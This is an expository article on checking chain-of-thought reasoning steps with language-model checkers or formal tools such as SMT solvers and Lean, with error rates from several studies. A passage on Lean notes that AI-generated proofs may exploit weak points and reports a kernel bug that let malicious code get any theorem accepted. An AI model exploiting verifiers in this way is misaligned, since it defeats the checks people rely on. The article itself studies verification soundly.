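# Checking reasoning steps with language models or formal checkers: reliability and shared errors

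## Reasoning steps, two kinds of checker and two kinds of mistake

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Step-level checking tests whether each claim in the chain follows from what came before. Developers use it to discard bad answers, to find where a solution went wrong, and to reward good reasoning during training. There are two main ways to automate the check. One is to ask a language model whether the step follows. The other is to translate the step into formal logic and have a program decide by fixed rules. Both methods accept some wrong steps and reject some correct ones.

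### A right answer with a wrong step

Suppose pens cost 3 dollars each, and Ana buys four of them with a 20-dollar note. Will she get more than 5 dollars back? A model might write:

1. Four pens at 3 dollars each cost 12 dollars.
2. Ana pays 20 dollars for goods that cost 12 dollars, so she gets 9 dollars back.
3. Nine is more than 5, so the answer is yes.

The answer is right, but step 2 is wrong because the change is 8 dollars. A grader who checked only the last line would give the chain full marks.

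The model that wrote the chain is the *generator*. A *step* is one claim in the chain, together with the premises it is said to follow from. A step is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. Step 3 is valid because if Ana does get 9 dollars back, she gets more than 5. Its premise is false, but the mistake is in step 2. A chain is *valid* if every step in it is valid. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write this as V(S) = V(s₁) ∧ V(s₂) ∧ … ∧ V(sₙ), where each V is 1 for valid and 0 for invalid.

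They also give a real case from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model was asked how much more likely it is to roll a number above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. It put the first probability at 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the second at 1/12 instead of 1/4. Both pairs differ by 1/4, so the two errors cancelled and the model gave the correct answer, 25%.

Such cases are common, at least in the models and tasks that researchers have measured. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of the chains with at least one step unfaithful to that text still reached the correct answer. In some of these chains, the model used memorised knowledge that happened to match the answer key. In others, it corrected its mistake in a later step. (A corrected chain still counts as invalid under the definition above, since it still contains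 the bad step.) *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) measures the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. Over 10,734 chains from three models of seven to eight billion parameters, that share ranged from 50% for Mistral-7B to 69% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The study counts reasoning as flawed if it scores under 0.8 on the study's own scale, and a different cut-off would change the figures.

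A chain of reasoning can be valid and still rest on a misreading of the question. Ling and colleagues describe a problem about a girl with 10 quarters and 17 pennies, in which the model took "pennies" as a unit of money and converted the quarters too. The later steps followed from that misreading, and their check did not catch it. Validity also depends on what counts as a premise. Someone who eats 4 apples a day eats 120 in November only if November has 30 days, which the question never mentions. Ling and colleagues let a step draw on common knowledge of this kind, but a formal checker needs the fact written down. Finally, a valid written chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) states this limit for its own measures of written reasoning.

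### Asking a model

A *model checker* here is a language model that judges whether a step or chain is correct. (This is unrelated to model checking, an older technique for verifying hardware and software.) In Ling and colleagues' version, the prompt contains the premises, the step, and an instruction to double-check the reasoning and finish with "yes" or "no". The prompt can leave out everything else because the generator must cite each step's premises as it writes, in a format they call Natural Program. A script takes the verdict from the last sentence of the reply. If the reply ends with something like "not applicable", the script records a yes, so a step the checker failed to judge is accepted.

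Another common arrangement is to give the model the whole solution and ask for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*.

A language-model checker needs no translation and can take on any subject that people write about, but no fixed rule determines its verdict. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on finding structural defects in argument graphs, which are diagrams of which claims support or attack which. They gave it 112 correct graphs three times each, with the randomness setting close to zero, and its verdicts differed between identical calls on 6.2% of them. A rule-based program for the same job gave the same verdict every time and took about a millisecond, compared with the model's 2.8 seconds. The numbers may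 differ for deductive steps.

### Applying fixed rules

A *formal checker* is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether a formal statement follows from its premises or a formal proof is correct. It cannot process ordinary English, so a *formalizer*, usually a language model, must first translate the reasoning step into a formal statement.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a formal checker that searches for values of the variables that make a set of formulas all true. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that the same search can prove a theorem, because a formula is always true exactly when its negation can never be true. To test a reasoning step, one gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. The step is valid if no values make them all true.

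For step 2 of Ana's chain the formulas would be:

- cost = 12
- paid = 20
- change = paid − cost
- change ≠ 9

The solver finds values that satisfy the formulas, with change = 8. These values are a counterexample, so the step is invalid. For step 3, the formulas are change = 9 and change ≤ 5. No number satisfies both, so the step passes.

The "theories" in the name are built-in rules for numbers, strings, arrays and other types of data, so the user doesn't have to define operations such as subtraction. The method also works without numbers. *Propositional Logic*, a page from a guide to the solver Z3, shows that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. Denying the conclusion means making p true and r false. But if p is true, the first premise makes q true and the second makes r true, which contradicts r being false.

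This test passes any conclusion if the premises contradict one another, because no values can satisfy them all. A mistake in translating one premise can therefore make the solver accept a conclusion that doesn't follow from the original premises.

Lean, the other formal checker most relevant here, is a proof assistant, a language in which people and programs state theorems and write proofs for a machine to check. The reference manual for Lean describes a small core program, the kernel, that only checks finished proofs in Lean's basic logic. Users seldom write such proofs by hand. They call tactics, which are programs that build proofs. Because the kernel checks whatever the tactics build, a bug in a tactic may waste a user's time but does not cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

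The kernel does not search for proofs, so step checking needs a further program, a prover, to find them. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, a benchmark for formalizers, illustrate the procedure with a step about three real numbers: a > b and b > c, so a > c. The formalizer writes only the statement:

`theorem transitivity : ∀ (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c), a > c`

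The prover then looks for a proof that the kernel accepts. It also looks for a proof that some a, b and c satisfy the premises but break the conclusion. If the conclusion is changed to c > a, this second search can succeed with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1. If neither search succeeds, the verdict is *undecided*. The verdict is also undecided when the formalizer produces no usable statement or an SMT solver stops without an answer. An undecided verdict is no evidence that the step is wrong, since the prover may have missed a proof that exists.

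An SMT solver does the search and gives the verdict in one large program, so its users have to trust all of it. According to *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* in *Communications of the ACM*, finding proofs takes a few hundred thousand lines of code, while checking them takes only a few thousand. Some solvers therefore now output a proof that a small separate checker or the kernel of a proof assistant can check.

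### False accepts and false rejects

A checker can pass a wrong step or fail a correct one. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with counts from a test by Ling and colleagues. In that test, GPT-3.5-turbo checked 50 valid and 50 flawed reasoning chains for problems from MATH, a set of harder mathematics questions.

| | Checker passes it | Checker fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain is correct** | right to accept: 35 | false reject: 15 |
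| **Chain is wrong** | false accept: 12 | right to reject: 38 |

The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong items that the checker passes, here 12 of 50, or 24%. The *false-reject rate* is the share of correct items that it fails, here 15 of 50, or 30%. A single accuracy figure can hide a high rate of either mistake. A checker that passed everything would have a false-reject rate of zero and a false-accept rate of 100%, but it would still score 90% accuracy on a test set where 90% of the steps are correct.

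The two rates also trade off against each other. When Zhou and colleagues altered a model checker's internal activations to make it stricter, it caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions.

A checker's error rate per step can differ greatly from its error rate per chain. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts every step of a valid ten-step chain only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

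Most papers report "false positives" and "false negatives" instead, and they disagree about which class is positive. Ling and colleagues write of a low rate of false positives for valid chains, so their positive is a chain that the checker flags as wrong, and their false positive is a false reject. Bąba and Chudziak use the term the same way, reporting a false-positive rate of 9.8% for objections to 11 of 112 correct graphs. Cornish and colleagues use it in the opposite sense. Their false-positive rate is the share of deliberately spoiled steps that end up with a proof, which is a false-accept rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, also counts a reward for an incorrect response as a false positive. The checker's "false-positive rate" on the MATH chains above is therefore 30% in the first sense and 24% in the second.

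The results from Zhou and colleagues convert only partly into false-reject and false-accept rates. They count a fully correct solution as a positive, so 1 minus their true-positive rate is the false-reject rate. But 1 minus their true-negative rate is only an upper limit on the false-accept rate, because they also count it as a failure when a checker rejects a flawed solution but identifies the wrong step as the error.

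The numbers also depend on whether the standard is a correct answer or valid reasoning, and on how undecided verdicts are counted. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning, so a checker that passed Ana's chain would be right by the first standard and wrong by the second. Counting undecided verdicts as rejections raises the false-reject rate. Leaving them out can make a checker look better than it is, because the hard steps tend to drop out with them. Cornish and colleagues keep undecided verdicts in the denominator.

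### What a formal guarantee covers

A formal checker is *sound* if everything it accepts actually follows. Soundness doesn't limit false rejects or undecided verdicts, since a checker that accepted nothing would be sound. It prevents false accepts, but only after the step has been formalized. If the formalizer replaces the 9 in Ana's second step with an 8, Lean will correctly prove the new statement, and Ana's wrong step will pass. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. A formalizer that is a language model may also miss the same errors as the generator.

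Lean's guidance on validating proofs also separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and its checks address the first. The editor can mark a theorem as successful even if it depends on unfinished work elsewhere, so users should also list the axioms behind the proof. The guidance puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, which may exploit the system's weak points. For high-risk cases it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves the statement originally set. Users must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, and the wording of the statement, among other things.

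The kernel's code has failed at least once. In a release note on 28 July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even with comparator in use. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug. However, Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Unlike a mistranslation, which can happen by accident, such exploits take deliberate effort.

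The arrangement works very well for long proofs of short statements. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts the proof at roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof. No one could read that much code, but the hypothesis is short enough for mathematicians to inspect. In a chain of thought, the proofs are mostly short, but every step brings a new statement that a person or a machine has to compare with the original sentence.

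## Writing a chain so that each step can be checked alone

A language model checking one step of a long solution has to work out which earlier statements the step relies on. GPT-3.5-turbo did this badly in 2023. Ling and colleagues gave it whole chains from six sets of problems, along with two worked examples of a check, and asked whether the reasoning was correct. It passed 97% of the valid chains and 93% of the faulty ones.

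They blamed the irrelevant text in the prompt. A late step often depends on only two or three earlier statements, and the rest can distract the model, so their step-by-step check gives the model only the premises that a step cites. A formal checker needs those premises too, since anyone who states a step in Lean has to list its hypotheses. Ordinary chains of thought don't show which premises each step uses, so either the generator has to record them as it writes or another model has to recover them afterwards.

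### Natural Program

The prompt for Natural Program, Ling and colleagues' format, tells the generator to write down the statements in the question with numbers, then to answer step by step and cite the numbers of the statements that each step uses. One or two worked examples in the prompt are enough to teach the format, with no further training. Ana's chain from the previous section would come out like this:

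- #1. Pens cost 3 dollars each.
- #2. Ana buys four pens.
- #3. Ana pays with a 20-dollar note.
- #4. Will she get more than 5 dollars back?
- #5. (by #1, #2) The four pens cost 12 dollars.
- #6. (by #3, #5) Ana gets 9 dollars back.
- #7. (by #4, #6) Nine is more than 5, so the answer is yes.

To check #6, the model checker receives #3, #5 and #6, but not the price of a pen or the original question. The prompt also contains a worked example that checks three things: whether every number in the step comes from the premises, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the arithmetic is right. If any of these checks fails, the verdict is "no".

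A step can fail this check even when its arithmetic is right. In one problem, GPT-3.5-turbo had to calculate April's rainfall from two facts, which it numbered: 0.81 inches fell in March (#1), and 0.35 inches less fell in April (#2). Its first step correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches, but it was marked only "(by #2)" when it also needed #1. A checker that receives only #2 has no source for the 0.81, so it should reject the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a caught error, though a teacher marking the solution would probably let it pass.

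When the checker looked for the source of each number, it wrongly accepted some steps and wrongly rejected others. In one case the only premise was a question about how long five people would take to paint a house. The step assumed that one person takes 240 hours and concluded that five take 48. The checker found no source for the 240 but accepted it anyway as the result of a calculation from other numbers. In another case it rejected a correct step about doughnut sales on the grounds that 120 had no source, although a premise gave 10 × 12 = 120.

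### How much the cutting helped

GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, so the error rates below are out of date, but the comparison between methods is still useful. Each problem set had 50 valid and 50 faulty items. GSM8K contains school word problems, AQuA harder multiple-choice problems, and AddSub simple addition and subtraction. The answers to Date problems are calendar dates, and the answers to Last Letters problems are the last letters of several words, joined together.

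| Problems | Whole chain: false accepts | Whole chain: false rejects | By step: false accepts | By step: false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98% | 2% | 16% | 16% |
| AQuA | 96% | 4% | 38% | 28% |
| MATH | 100% | 0% | 24% | 30% |
| AddSub | 94% | 8% | 60% | 5% |
| Date | 74% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Last Letters | 94% | 4% | 94% | 4% |
| **Overall** | **93%** | **3%** | **46%** | **15%** |

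Checking step by step caught 54% of the faulty items instead of 7%, but the false-accept rate was still high at 46%. Some of those false accepts may have occurred because the script counts an unclear reply as a "yes".

It is also unclear whether the faulty items were whole chains or single steps. Ling and colleagues call them chains when describing the experiment but single steps in their table captions. If they were chains, a checker could get credit for catching a faulty one after rejecting only a correct step and missing the real error, because a chain fails if the checker rejects any of its steps.

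A further comparison varied the premises and the worked example in the step-by-step prompt:

| Prompt for each step | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| All premises, one worked example | 52% | 34% |
| Minimal premises, no worked example | 69% | 25% |
| Minimal premises, one worked example | 46% | 15% |

Removing the irrelevant premises lowered the false-reject rate by 19 points but the false-accept rate by only 6. Much of the drop in false rejects came from the Date problems, where the checker rejected 74% of valid items when it had all the premises and 10% when it had the minimal set. The worked example helped more with catching errors, lowering the false-accept rate from 69% to 46%. Checking by step with all the premises had already lowered that rate from 93% to 52%. So irrelevant premises, the cause first suspected, seem to explain only a small part of the missed errors.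 The rest of the gain came from splitting the chain and from the more detailed instructions, whose effects the experiment did not separate.

Splitting up the chain made no difference on Last Letters. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because each step depends on all the earlier ones, so little can be left out. The worked example may also be a cause, since its tests are about numbers and sums. Without the example, the checker caught 80% of faulty items but passed only 12% of valid ones, which is no better overall.

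Better checking did not produce better final answers. Ling and colleagues generated ten chains per problem, discarded those that failed the check, and took a majority vote among the rest. Accuracy was slightly lower than with a vote among all ten, for example falling from 92.98% to 92.60% on Last Letters. On GSM8K, the vote was close enough for the filter to matter in only 8.4% of problems. In those problems, the filter discarded 46.2% of the chains with right answers and 40.6% of the chains with wrong answers, so the right answer lost a larger share of its votes. Most of the discarded right-answer chains (76.3%) contained bad reasoning, so the filter was usually correct to reject them, even though doing so made the final answers less accurate.

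### Finding the premises afterwards

Natural Program only works if the generator writes in the required format. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) presents PARC, a method that starts from ordinary chains and uses a model to find each step's premises. A step's premises are a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, so removing any one makes verification impossible.

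Leaving out a needed premise is worse than including an unnecessary one, because it makes a correct step look unsupported, while an extra premise makes the prompt longer. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on GSM8K and 90% on MATH. About 14% of the premises it listed on GSM8K and 31% on MATH were unnecessary. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each pair of steps separately. This took many more model calls and mostly added unnecessary links, because the models often listed a premise of a premise as if the step used it directly.

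They then compared a checker that received the whole chain so far with one that received only the premises. On GSM8K chains with wrong final answers, Llama 3.1 70B correctly labelled 61% of the steps that contained a new error when given the whole chain and 75% when given only the premises. Its false-reject rate rose from 3% to 11%. GPT-4o went from 48% to 55% on new errors, and its false-reject rate rose from 4% to 6%. The drawback was much larger for small models. On MATH chains with correct answers, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91% to 51%.

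The effect on false rejects is the opposite of what Ling and colleagues found. The two experiments used different models and prompts, and only Natural Program had the generator choose the premises. Narrowing the context can evidently make a checker stricter or more lenient about correct steps, so anyone who narrows it has to measure both error rates.

Premise links also help catch steps that are valid but rest on an earlier mistake, like the last step of Ana's chain. Mukherjee and colleagues call these accumulation errors. With the whole chain in the prompt, GPT-4o identified only 13% of them. PARC checks each step on its own, then follows the links and marks any valid step that has a faulty premise. This raised the share to 45%. However, PARC can miss an inherited error if a link is missing, and it will wrongly mark a valid step if a spurious link connects it to a faulty one.

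Imperfect links made little difference to accuracy in these tests. GPT-4o's average accuracy on GSM8K was 79.8% with the premises it had found and 78.7% with the reference premises. Another model, o1-preview, produced the reference labels. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and disagreed with its premises in 4 and with its error labels in 5.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification*, trust extracted premises less. They argue that the right way to divide reasoning into steps depends on how much structure it already has. Their most structured test is a triangle of sums, in which each row contains the sums of neighbouring pairs from the row above, down to a single number. A program altered one digit in half of the triangles. With eight starting numbers, there are 28 additions to check. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it checked them all at once and 98.1 when it checked them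 one at a time, on a scale that combines accuracy on correct and faulty cases. With two starting numbers, there is only one addition, and dividing the check into steps made no real difference.

For ordinary prose the steps are larger, so the checker receives one paragraph at a time, along with all earlier paragraphs that have passed. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B on MATH problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first wrong step of each solution.

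| Method | Correct solutions rejected | First error missed or misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 4% | 67% |
| Single steps with extracted premises (PARC) | 13% | 46% |
| Paragraphs with all earlier text | 11% | 39% |

The paragraph method had the best combined score in most comparisons. But it differs from PARC in the size of the pieces and the amount of context, so the result does not show which difference mattered. Fang and colleagues also took the PARC figures from its authors' replies to reviewers instead of running the method themselves.

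### Rejecting when any run finds an error

A single run of a model checker can miss an error that another run of the same model catches. A majority vote, the usual way to combine several runs, works badly if most of them miss the error. If each of five independent runs has a 30% chance of catching it, the chance that at least three do is only about 16%, while the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

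Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof as soon as any run finds an error. In their tests, adding runs changed the results of majority voting almost not at all but kept improving those of this pessimistic rule. Ling and colleagues had also gained little from repeated votes on each step. The pessimistic rule also rejects more correct proofs, because false rejects build up over runs as they do over the steps of a chain. The same mistakes tend to recur across runs of one model, so both the improvement and the increase in false rejects are usually smaller than they would be with independent runs.

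Their best version combines the rule with splitting the proof into parts. The model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. Bad proofs often fail an early check, which leaves more compute for checking the others closely. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini's false-accept rate on 1,000 graded solutions to Olympiad problems fell from about 34% to 18%, but its false-reject rate rose from 8% to 15%.

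Some of those false rejects were really mistakes by the human graders. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that the benchmark marked as correct and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders overlooked in 9 of them and a minor flaw in another 9, while its objections to the other 2 were nonsense. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The review covered only rejected proofs, so it doesn't show how many errors both the graders and the models missed.

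### Pseudo-Formalization

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas for long mathematical proofs. The method structures a proof like a formal one but keeps it in ordinary mathematical English. It divides the proof into modules, each a triple (P, c, π), where P is the premises, c is the conclusion and π is the argument for c.

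Two structures connect the modules. A dependency graph has an arrow from one module to another when the first uses the second's conclusion. The arrows must not form a loop, since that would make the proof circular. A separate tree records which modules share assumptions, so that a lemma inside a section about a vector space S doesn't have to introduce S again. To check a module, the model receives the module's premises (including inherited ones), its conclusion and argument, and the statements of the modules that the argument uses. The model treats those statements as true. But if a statement holds only for positive x, the argument has to show that x is positive before using it.

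If every module passes and every verdict is right, the whole proof is right, because each module can be established in turn, starting with those that use no others. Barkallah and colleagues also prove that if the modules are short and the tree is shallow, the text needed for each check stays below a fixed length however long the proof is. This does not guarantee that the model's verdicts are accurate, but the hope is that models make fewer mistakes on shorter inputs.

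The full procedure has four stages:

1. **Translation.** A model rewrites the proof as modules, with instructions not to repair anything. Further calls compare the rewrite with the original and ask for corrections. After a few failed attempts, the procedure goes ahead with the last version anyway.
2. **Block Verification.** The model checks each module separately and reports any errors.
3. **Calibration.** Another call compares those reports with the original proof. It discards complaints about flaws that the rewrite introduced, along with trivial ones, and assigns the remaining errors to places in the original.
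4. **Repetition.** The procedure runs several times and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it, following Huang and colleagues.

In one solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an early lemma showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later argument used the lemma as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2. The checker caught the mismatch when the lemma's exact wording appeared next to the argument that used it.

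### Results on competition and research proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with a single-prompt review of the whole proof by the same model, running both the same number of times. They report recall, the share of known errors that the checker finds, and precision, the share of reported errors that match a known one. The false-accept rate is 1 minus recall. Precision can't be converted into a false-reject rate without knowing the number of correct steps.

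Hard2Verify contains 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, with a label for every step. After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, which means a false-accept rate of about 10%. The modular method made 28% fewer false complaints per proof. The benchmark labels a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, so some of the steps labeled wrong are valid in the sense used here.

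Research papers were much harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors had later announced a correction to a particular result. They ran the checkers on the uncorrected versions, which contained 109 known errors. The modular method found more of these errors than the single prompt and made fewer complaints that matched no known error. But after eight runs, both still missed roughly 40% of the errors. The true miss rate could be higher, because a complaint counted as a match if it identified the right theorem, even if the reason it gave was wrong. Some of the unmatched complaints, though, may have been about real errors that the authors never announced.

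The third test counted an error as found only if the checker gave the right reason. It used AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that sets research problems for AI systems and has mathematicians referee the results. The test included only proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 3 correct proofs and 13 flawed ones with 24 errors in total. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the modular method and 54% with the single prompt. Precision was almost the same, at 0.77 and 0.76. More runs raised the modular method's recall to 71% but barely changed the single prompt's recall, which suggests that the single prompt kept missing the same errors.

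This is weak evidence on its own. The gap in a single run is about three errors. The researchers also used a model to decide which complaints matched the referees' reports, and they disagreed with two of the eight accepted matches they inspected for the modular method.

To find out which stages mattered, they removed them one at a time on Hard2Verify:

- Without the comparison between the rewrite and the original, results got slightly worse and the cost fell by about a quarter.
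- Without Block Verification, so that one call judged the whole rewritten proof, results were worse than the full method but still better than the single prompt.
- Without calibration, results fell below the single prompt.
- When the model checked each original step separately, with the full solution in view but no rewriting, it made fewer false complaints but missed more errors. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the single prompt found in one call.

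The last of these results seems to conflict with the early success of Natural Program. GPT-3.5-turbo did much better when it checked steps separately, even with all the premises in view. GPT-5.4 mini is much better at reading a whole solution, and splitting alone did not help it find more errors. It did help to rewrite the proof so that each piece stated what it assumed and what it proved, and then to check the reported errors against the original.

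Eight runs of the method cost $264 on Hard2Verify, compared with $30 for the single prompt, and $772 on the arXiv papers, compared with $76. Comparisons at equal numbers of runs are therefore not at equal cost. Barkallah and colleagues argue that extra runs of the single prompt would not close the gap, and on First Proof its flat recall supports them.

### Errors between the steps

Some errors occur in how steps are combined rather than in any single step. A proof might use n for the number of points in one lemma and for the number of lines in another. Both lemmas can be true, but a step that combines them as if n meant the same thing would be wrong. Whether a checker can detect this depends on the module that combines the lemmas and on whether their statements define n. The rewriting instructions in Pseudo-Formalization therefore require each statement to include its own definitions.

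A proof can also be valid at every step but answer the wrong question, as in the misreading of "pennies" that Natural Program's check missed. For the First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that compares the theorem with the original problem. It rejects a submission that adds an assumption, covers only some of the cases or proves a weaker conclusion. They added the same check to the single-prompt method.

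Catching other errors of this kind requires reading the original text as a whole. In the arXiv test, the calibration prompt included the full paper and invited the model to report errors that spanned several modules or lay in the prose between them. In the First Proof test, the calibration prompt did not let the model add errors in modules that had passed. An error visible only when two such modules were read together could therefore be missed, unless the check against the original problem happened to catch it.

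## Checking steps with a language model and measuring its false accepts

Published error rates for model checkers vary too much for a developer to assume that one will hold for a new system. Natural Program's check accepted 46% of faulty items, while eight runs of the modular method missed about 10% of the wrong steps in competition proofs. The checkers differed, but so did the problems, the models that made the errors, and the way the researchers chose their test cases.

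### How to measure a checker

A developer who plans to rely on a model checker can measure it as follows:

1. Run the generator that will be in use on the kind of problems it will face, and collect its own mistakes instead of planting artificial ones.
2. Have experts label every step separately, according to whether it follows from its premises.
3. Continue until the sample contains enough wrong steps, ideally a few hundred.
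4. Run the checker with the prompt and settings it will have in use. Count the wrong steps it passes, the correct steps it fails, and the steps on which it gives no usable verdict.
5. Report the false-accept and false-reject rates with intervals, for steps and separately for whole chains.
6. Repeat all this when the generator, the checker or the prompt changes.

The third item takes the most work. If 5% of steps are wrong, experts have to label 2,000 steps to find about 100 wrong ones. If the checker accepts 30 of those 100, its measured false-accept rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 40%. With 400 wrong steps and the same rate, the interval would run from 26% to 35%. (These intervals, and those calculated below, use the Wilson formula for proportions.) The true uncertainty is larger if many steps come from the same few problems, because a checker that misreads a problem may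 misjudge several steps in it.

Chains with wrong final answers are a quick source of wrong steps. But many wrong steps occur in chains that reach the right answer, so the sample needs some from those chains too. A sample enriched with wrong steps can still give fair estimates of the checker's false-accept and false-reject rates if the wrong steps are typical of the generator. It can't directly show what share of accepted steps will be wrong in practice, because that also depends on how common errors are.

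In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent that checks each step strictly flagged all 10 invalid proofs in its test and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. With so few invalid proofs, zero false accepts is still compatible with a true false-accept rate as high as 28%.

Expert labels contain mistakes too. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) examined a large set of proofs whose human graders were right an estimated 90.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, agreed with the labels on 87.7% of proofs, so the set is of little use for telling it apart from a better checker.

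Checkers could also score well on the same set by using cues unrelated to whether a proof was correct. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that labeled a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle", right if it contained three hyphens in a row, and wrong otherwise. The rule scored 65%, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs used hyphens to separate sections. One remedy is to collect equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem from each generator, so that neither topic nor style predicts whether a solution is right.

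Changing the checker's prompt can affect the results as much as changing the model. Mahdavi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on another set, which had few correct proofs, first with a general prompt and then with a strict one written for Olympiad grading. With the general prompt, the model rejected about 5% of the correct proofs, but 58% of the proofs it accepted were wrong. With the strict prompt, it rejected 55% of the correct proofs, but only 6% of the proofs it accepted were wrong.

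Evaluating a checker that can decline to answer also requires counting its refusals. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline that rewrites an answer as separate steps and has language models certify them or decline. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, certified answers were correct 46 percentage points more often than answers overall, but the pipeline certified only 21% of attempts. In a diagnostic sample, 52 of 88 problems ended because the rewritten proof was malformed, before any judge had read it. Accuracy measured only on certified answers would leave out all of those failures.

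They also compared the pipeline with a method that samples several answers and keeps those that agree, using the same budget of output text for both. At about the same coverage, 87.6% of the pipeline's answers were right, compared with 82.9% of the other method's. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the test didn't show that checking the steps was better.

### From error rates to accepted steps

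Suppose a checker accepts 30% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 2,000 steps when errors are rare and when they are common.

| | 5% of steps are wrong | 50% of steps are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps accepted | 30 | 300 |
| Correct steps accepted | 1,805 | 950 |
| **Share of accepted steps that are wrong** | **1.6%** | **24%** |
| Wrong steps rejected | 70 | 700 |
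| Correct steps rejected | 95 | 50 |
| **Share of rejected steps that are correct** | **58%** | **7%** |

Both columns use the same checker. When the generator makes few errors, nearly all the steps the checker accepts are correct, but most of the steps it rejects are also correct. A quarter of the steps it accepts are wrong when the generator makes many errors, though its rejections are then usually right.

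*Beyond Compilation* (2026) found the first of these patterns in a related task, in which GPT-5.2 judged whether Lean statements matched the original mathematics. When an agent built for the study wrote the statements, 53 of the judge's 64 rejections identified real errors. When GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, wrote them, only 1 of 25 rejections did. The judge rejected correct translations about as often as before, but far fewer translations were wrong.

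If the checker's mistakes are independent, a correct ten-step chain passes only about 60% of the time, as calculated earlier. A chain with one wrong step passes with probability 0.30 × 0.95⁹, or about 19%. This chain-level false-accept rate is lower than the 30% for single steps because in about 11 of every 100 such chains, the checker accepts the wrong step but rejects a correct one.

Errors also add up across the steps of an accepted chain. If 5% of steps are wrong, independently of one another, 1.6% of accepted steps are wrong, but about 15% of accepted ten-step chains contain at least one wrong step.

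In real proofs, a small share of wrong steps can also affect a large share of proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) tests a system for checking ordinary-language proofs. Experts labeled 1,038 steps as correct and 117 as wrong. About a tenth of the steps were wrong, but 57 of the 137 proofs contained at least one wrong step. Another 24 proofs had no wrong steps but were incomplete, which checking each step on its own cannot detect.

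### Why accuracy misleads when correct chains are rare

When 5% of steps are wrong, the checker in the table gives the right verdict 94% of the time, while one that passes every step is right 95% of the time. On hard problems most chains are wrong, so a checker can score well by rejecting nearly everything. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge 429 competition proofs, first as wholes and then one step at a time, accepting a proof only if every step passed. The precision, recall and accuracy they report imply that only about 22% of the proofs were correct, and that step-by-step judging lowered the false-accept rate from about 8% to 1% but raised the false-reject rate from 21% to 64%. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 85%, even though the checker was now rejecting most of the correct proofs.

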